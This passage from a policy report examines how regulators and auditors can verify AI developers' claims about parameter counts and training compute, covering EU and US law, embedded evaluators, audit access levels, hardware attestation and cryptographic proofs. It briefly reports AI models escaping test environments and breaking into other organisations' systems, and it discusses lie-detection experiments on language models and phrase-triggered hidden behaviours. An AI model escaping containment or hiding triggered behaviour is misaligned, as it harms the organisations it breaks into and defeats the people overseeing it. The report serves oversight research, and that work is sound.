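The Commission has five years to impose a fine after the conduct ends. Each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before opening proceedings. These measures require a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, and a wrong parameter count alone would hardly be enough.

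### How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

The AI Office issued its first requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

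Virkkunen didn't name the companies, and the subjects she listed didn't include architecture, parameter counts or training compute. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their models had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. It could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

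The power to demand weights is therefore still untested in public. Using it would also take staff who can run and examine very large models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including claims about compute. The groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

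The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who has seen the training records could expose a false compute figure far more directly than a benchmark score could.

### Federal and state rules in the United States

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for testing that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

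In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies must give the testers a parameter count or a compute figure, or what happens if they give a false one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would add audit requirements for leading AI companies (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

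California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report on each new model with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't require any of them to disclose a model's architecture, parameter count or exact amount of compute.

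SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it prohibits large developers from making such statements about how they follow their own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A false parameter count would break this rule only if it made one of those statements misleading. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that it didn't apply when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

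New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also concentrates on safety protocols and incident reports. These are the main differences for someone checking a technical claim:

| Rules | Architecture or compute figures | Penalty for a false figure | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | authorities can obtain both | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | the Commission can require it |
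| US federal framework | not public | not public | not public |
| California's SB 53 | not required | up to $1 million, if it misleads about catastrophic risk or the safety framework | none |
| New York's RAISE Act | not required | up to $1 million, then $3 million, for false statements under the Act | none |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders have seen more of these companies' systems than any law in California or New York would require the companies to show them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, limited access to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

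Later arrangements go further. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

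An evaluator with an employee's access could probably look up a model's parameter count and compare it with the figure the company gave the AI Office. These evaluators mainly study safety, so whether they check depends on the agreed scope of their work. The public might still not learn the number, because companies tend to treat a model's size as confidential. If the agreement allowed it, an evaluator could say that the declared figure was correct without revealing it.

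Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators have no legal authority. The company invites them and could end the arrangement. The Commission's experts would get access through a legal decision, and a company that refused them could be fined.

### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

Researchers disagree about how much of this access an audit needs. The case for more is the subject of Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguish several kinds of access, and each would help with different claims about a closed model:

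| Access | What the auditor gets | Claims it could help check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | inputs and outputs | behaviour |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as token probabilities | width, if the probabilities are detailed enough |
| De facto white-box | any computation on the model, but no copy of the weights | parameter count and architecture |
| White-box | the weights and all internal computations | the same, with a copy to compare with the service |
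| Outside-the-box | code, documentation, training data and deployment details | training compute and the model's origin |

Casper and colleagues argue that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from a sample of its answers. Tests can easily miss rare failures, such as a hidden behaviour that only one phrase triggers. Auditors with black-box access also can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

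Most of Casper and colleagues' examples concern safety and discrimination, but their argument is at least as strong for technical disclosures. They quote Google's claim, made in 2021 while lobbying on the draft AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. That is arguable for performance, which an auditor can observe, but it doesn't work for training compute, because models trained with different amounts of compute can give identical answers.

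Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They argue that the training data, training procedure or architecture alone does not determine how the finished model behaves, because the same data or design can produce very different models. The model's answers are evidence about the specific system under audit. Collecting them reveals few trade secrets, and the same test works on models of any design.

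Cen and Alur also claim that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. This claim is too strong for a model behind a company's API, because the company could send an auditor's requests to a different model.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is often insufficient and that auditors may need log-probabilities or other information. They add that access to the architecture can reveal discrepancies between a company's claims and the deployed system. Casper and colleagues don't suggest that auditors stop querying models. To verify a declared parameter count, an auditor needs both inside access and queries, because counting the parameters in a file doesn't show that customers are using the model in that file.

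Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test to decide how much more access to grant. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the company's claim is true, and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. The presumption matters most when an outside estimate neither contradicts nor confirms a declared parameter count. The declared count then stands if the law presumes it is true, whereas a company that had to prove it would need to show its records. The AI Act already puts the burden of proof on companies in one case, when a developer argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold.

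### Experiments on access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. In each of three experiments, they trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had.

In the first experiment, the auditor estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. In the second, it had to notice when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to detect lies by language models. The researchers scored the last two using AUROC, the chance that the auditor rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect auditor gets 1.

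| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Detect swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies | four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | the first visible internal layer adds 0.13 | adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |

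The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so it makes sense that more outputs help most. The gain from more queries in that row applies to auditors with at least 10,000 parameters, because smaller ones couldn't make good use of the extra data.

The second experiment most closely resembles a company deceiving its auditor. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It improved when it could see the raw score and some of the internal layers. But the simulated developer always handed over the true internal values for the swapped input. A real company might fabricate those too, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a single answer.

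In the lie-detection experiment, an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90. An auditor with 100 conversations and access to a single layer scored 0.92, and one with that layer and 3,000 conversations scored 0.98. The auditors were much less reliable on kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access made the results worse.

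None of these experiments measured a model's size or training compute, so they don't show how many queries would replace inspecting the weights. Estimating size is probably more like the second task than the first. Asking a model ten times as many questions about obscure facts would reduce random error, but the auditor still wouldn't know how often those facts appeared in the training data.

### Tying a claim to the model in service

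Suppose the AI Office has counted the parameters in a company's files. It still has to establish that the company runs those files for its customers, and a further inspection would show this only for the day of the visit. Attestation could provide more continuous evidence. It is a signed statement by hardware about what it is running, and for an AI model it would work roughly like this:

1. The server computes a hash of its software, and that software computes a hash of the weights it loads.
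2. A chip signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it recorded during its inspection.

Cai, Shi and colleagues, who studied model substitution, consider this kind of protected hardware a practical way to prove which model a service runs. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that running language models in the chips' protected mode reduced performance by less than 7% for typical queries, and by almost nothing for large models.

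Attestation is vulnerable because the company under examination may have physical access to the chips. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted secret attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost less than $1,000 to build. Someone with such keys could sign false statements. Attestation also covers only the machines that take part, so the regulator needs a way to confirm that customers' requests go to those machines.

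A company can also use cryptography to prove which model produced an answer, without anyone having to trust a chip. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then sends an answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes a lot of computation. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. Leading models are far larger, and customers expect answers within seconds.

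A regulator could reduce the cost by asking for proofs of a random sample of past answers. If a company used a substitute for 1% of requests, the chance that a sample of n answers includes at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 300 answers, this is about 95%. The company would have to record every answer before it knew which ones the regulator would choose. A valid proof shows only that the company used the committed weights, so someone with inside access still has to confirm that those weights belong to the model in the documentation.

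Claims about training compute require different evidence. A company can keep its chip logs and save copies of the model throughout training. An auditor could then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results. If 10% of the stretches were invented, checking 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of exposing at least one. Because ordinary training isn't exactly repeatable, either the auditor has to allow for some difference in the results or the developer has to use reproducible operations from the start, as *OPEN-1B* did.

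These reruns can show that the recorded training took place, but not that the company recorded all of it. This is a serious gap, because a company trying to stay below a compute threshold would leave training out. The auditor also needs to account for the company's chips. Suppose the logs of a data centre show 10,000 Nvidia H100s training one model for 60 days. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilisation, that gives:

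10,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations

A company that had declared 8 × 10²⁴ would have to explain what the chips were doing for the rest of the time. Bills from a cloud provider or an electricity supplier would be especially useful for this check, because a different company issues them.

### Where outside tests still help

Inspections take time and skilled staff, so a regulator has to choose which companies to inspect. An estimate that is too weak to justify a fine can still help it choose. In the earlier example with 2,000 disclosures, inspecting the 165 companies that the test flagged would uncover 70 false disclosures, while inspecting 165 at random would uncover about eight.

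In the EU, the Commission can request information from a company after a "duly substantiated request" from the scientific panel, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Measurements published by outsiders could help the panel substantiate its request. They could also help the AI Office argue that a company's answers were insufficient, which it has to establish before it can evaluate a model for compliance.

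Outside tests become more powerful after an inspection because the regulator may have a trusted copy of the model, which independent researchers lack. For example, officials with access to the weights could run API-TAIL on GPT or Claude, although it often fails to detect a developer's own older release.

Officials can also use outside measurements to decide where to check that a company's documents are up to date. For example, they could check after a change in response times like the one Epoch AI found between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

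Unidentifiable individuals ran most of the shadow APIs that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found, so regulators would have no obvious recipient for a formal request. A foreign developer might ignore a request, and the EU could have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no assets there. Officials can still test such a model if they can reach its API. Authorities in countries without laws like the AI Act are in a similar position with every closed model, because they can't compel the developer to disclose anything.

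Researchers and customers have no legal powers, but they can discover things that officials miss. An X user, for example, noticed that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi model. In the EU, they can now take such findings to the AI Office, which, according to Mätzler, has launched a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

Terms of service can discourage this work. OpenAI's terms of use have for years prohibited customers from trying to reverse engineer its models or discover their underlying components, except where the law overrides the ban. Measuring a model's width could plausibly violate such terms, and a company could close the researcher's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good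 faith. Their proposal mainly concerns safety research, so it might not protect someone who measures a model's architecture.

Trade secrecy also limits what official auditors can see and publish. Cen and Alur note that California's privacy law doesn't require companies to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential. The AI Act gives the Commission much deeper access, but the Commission's experts must also protect business secrets. Even independent researchers may have to agree not to publish some of what they find, as Carlini and colleagues did with the widths of two GPT-3.5-turbo models.
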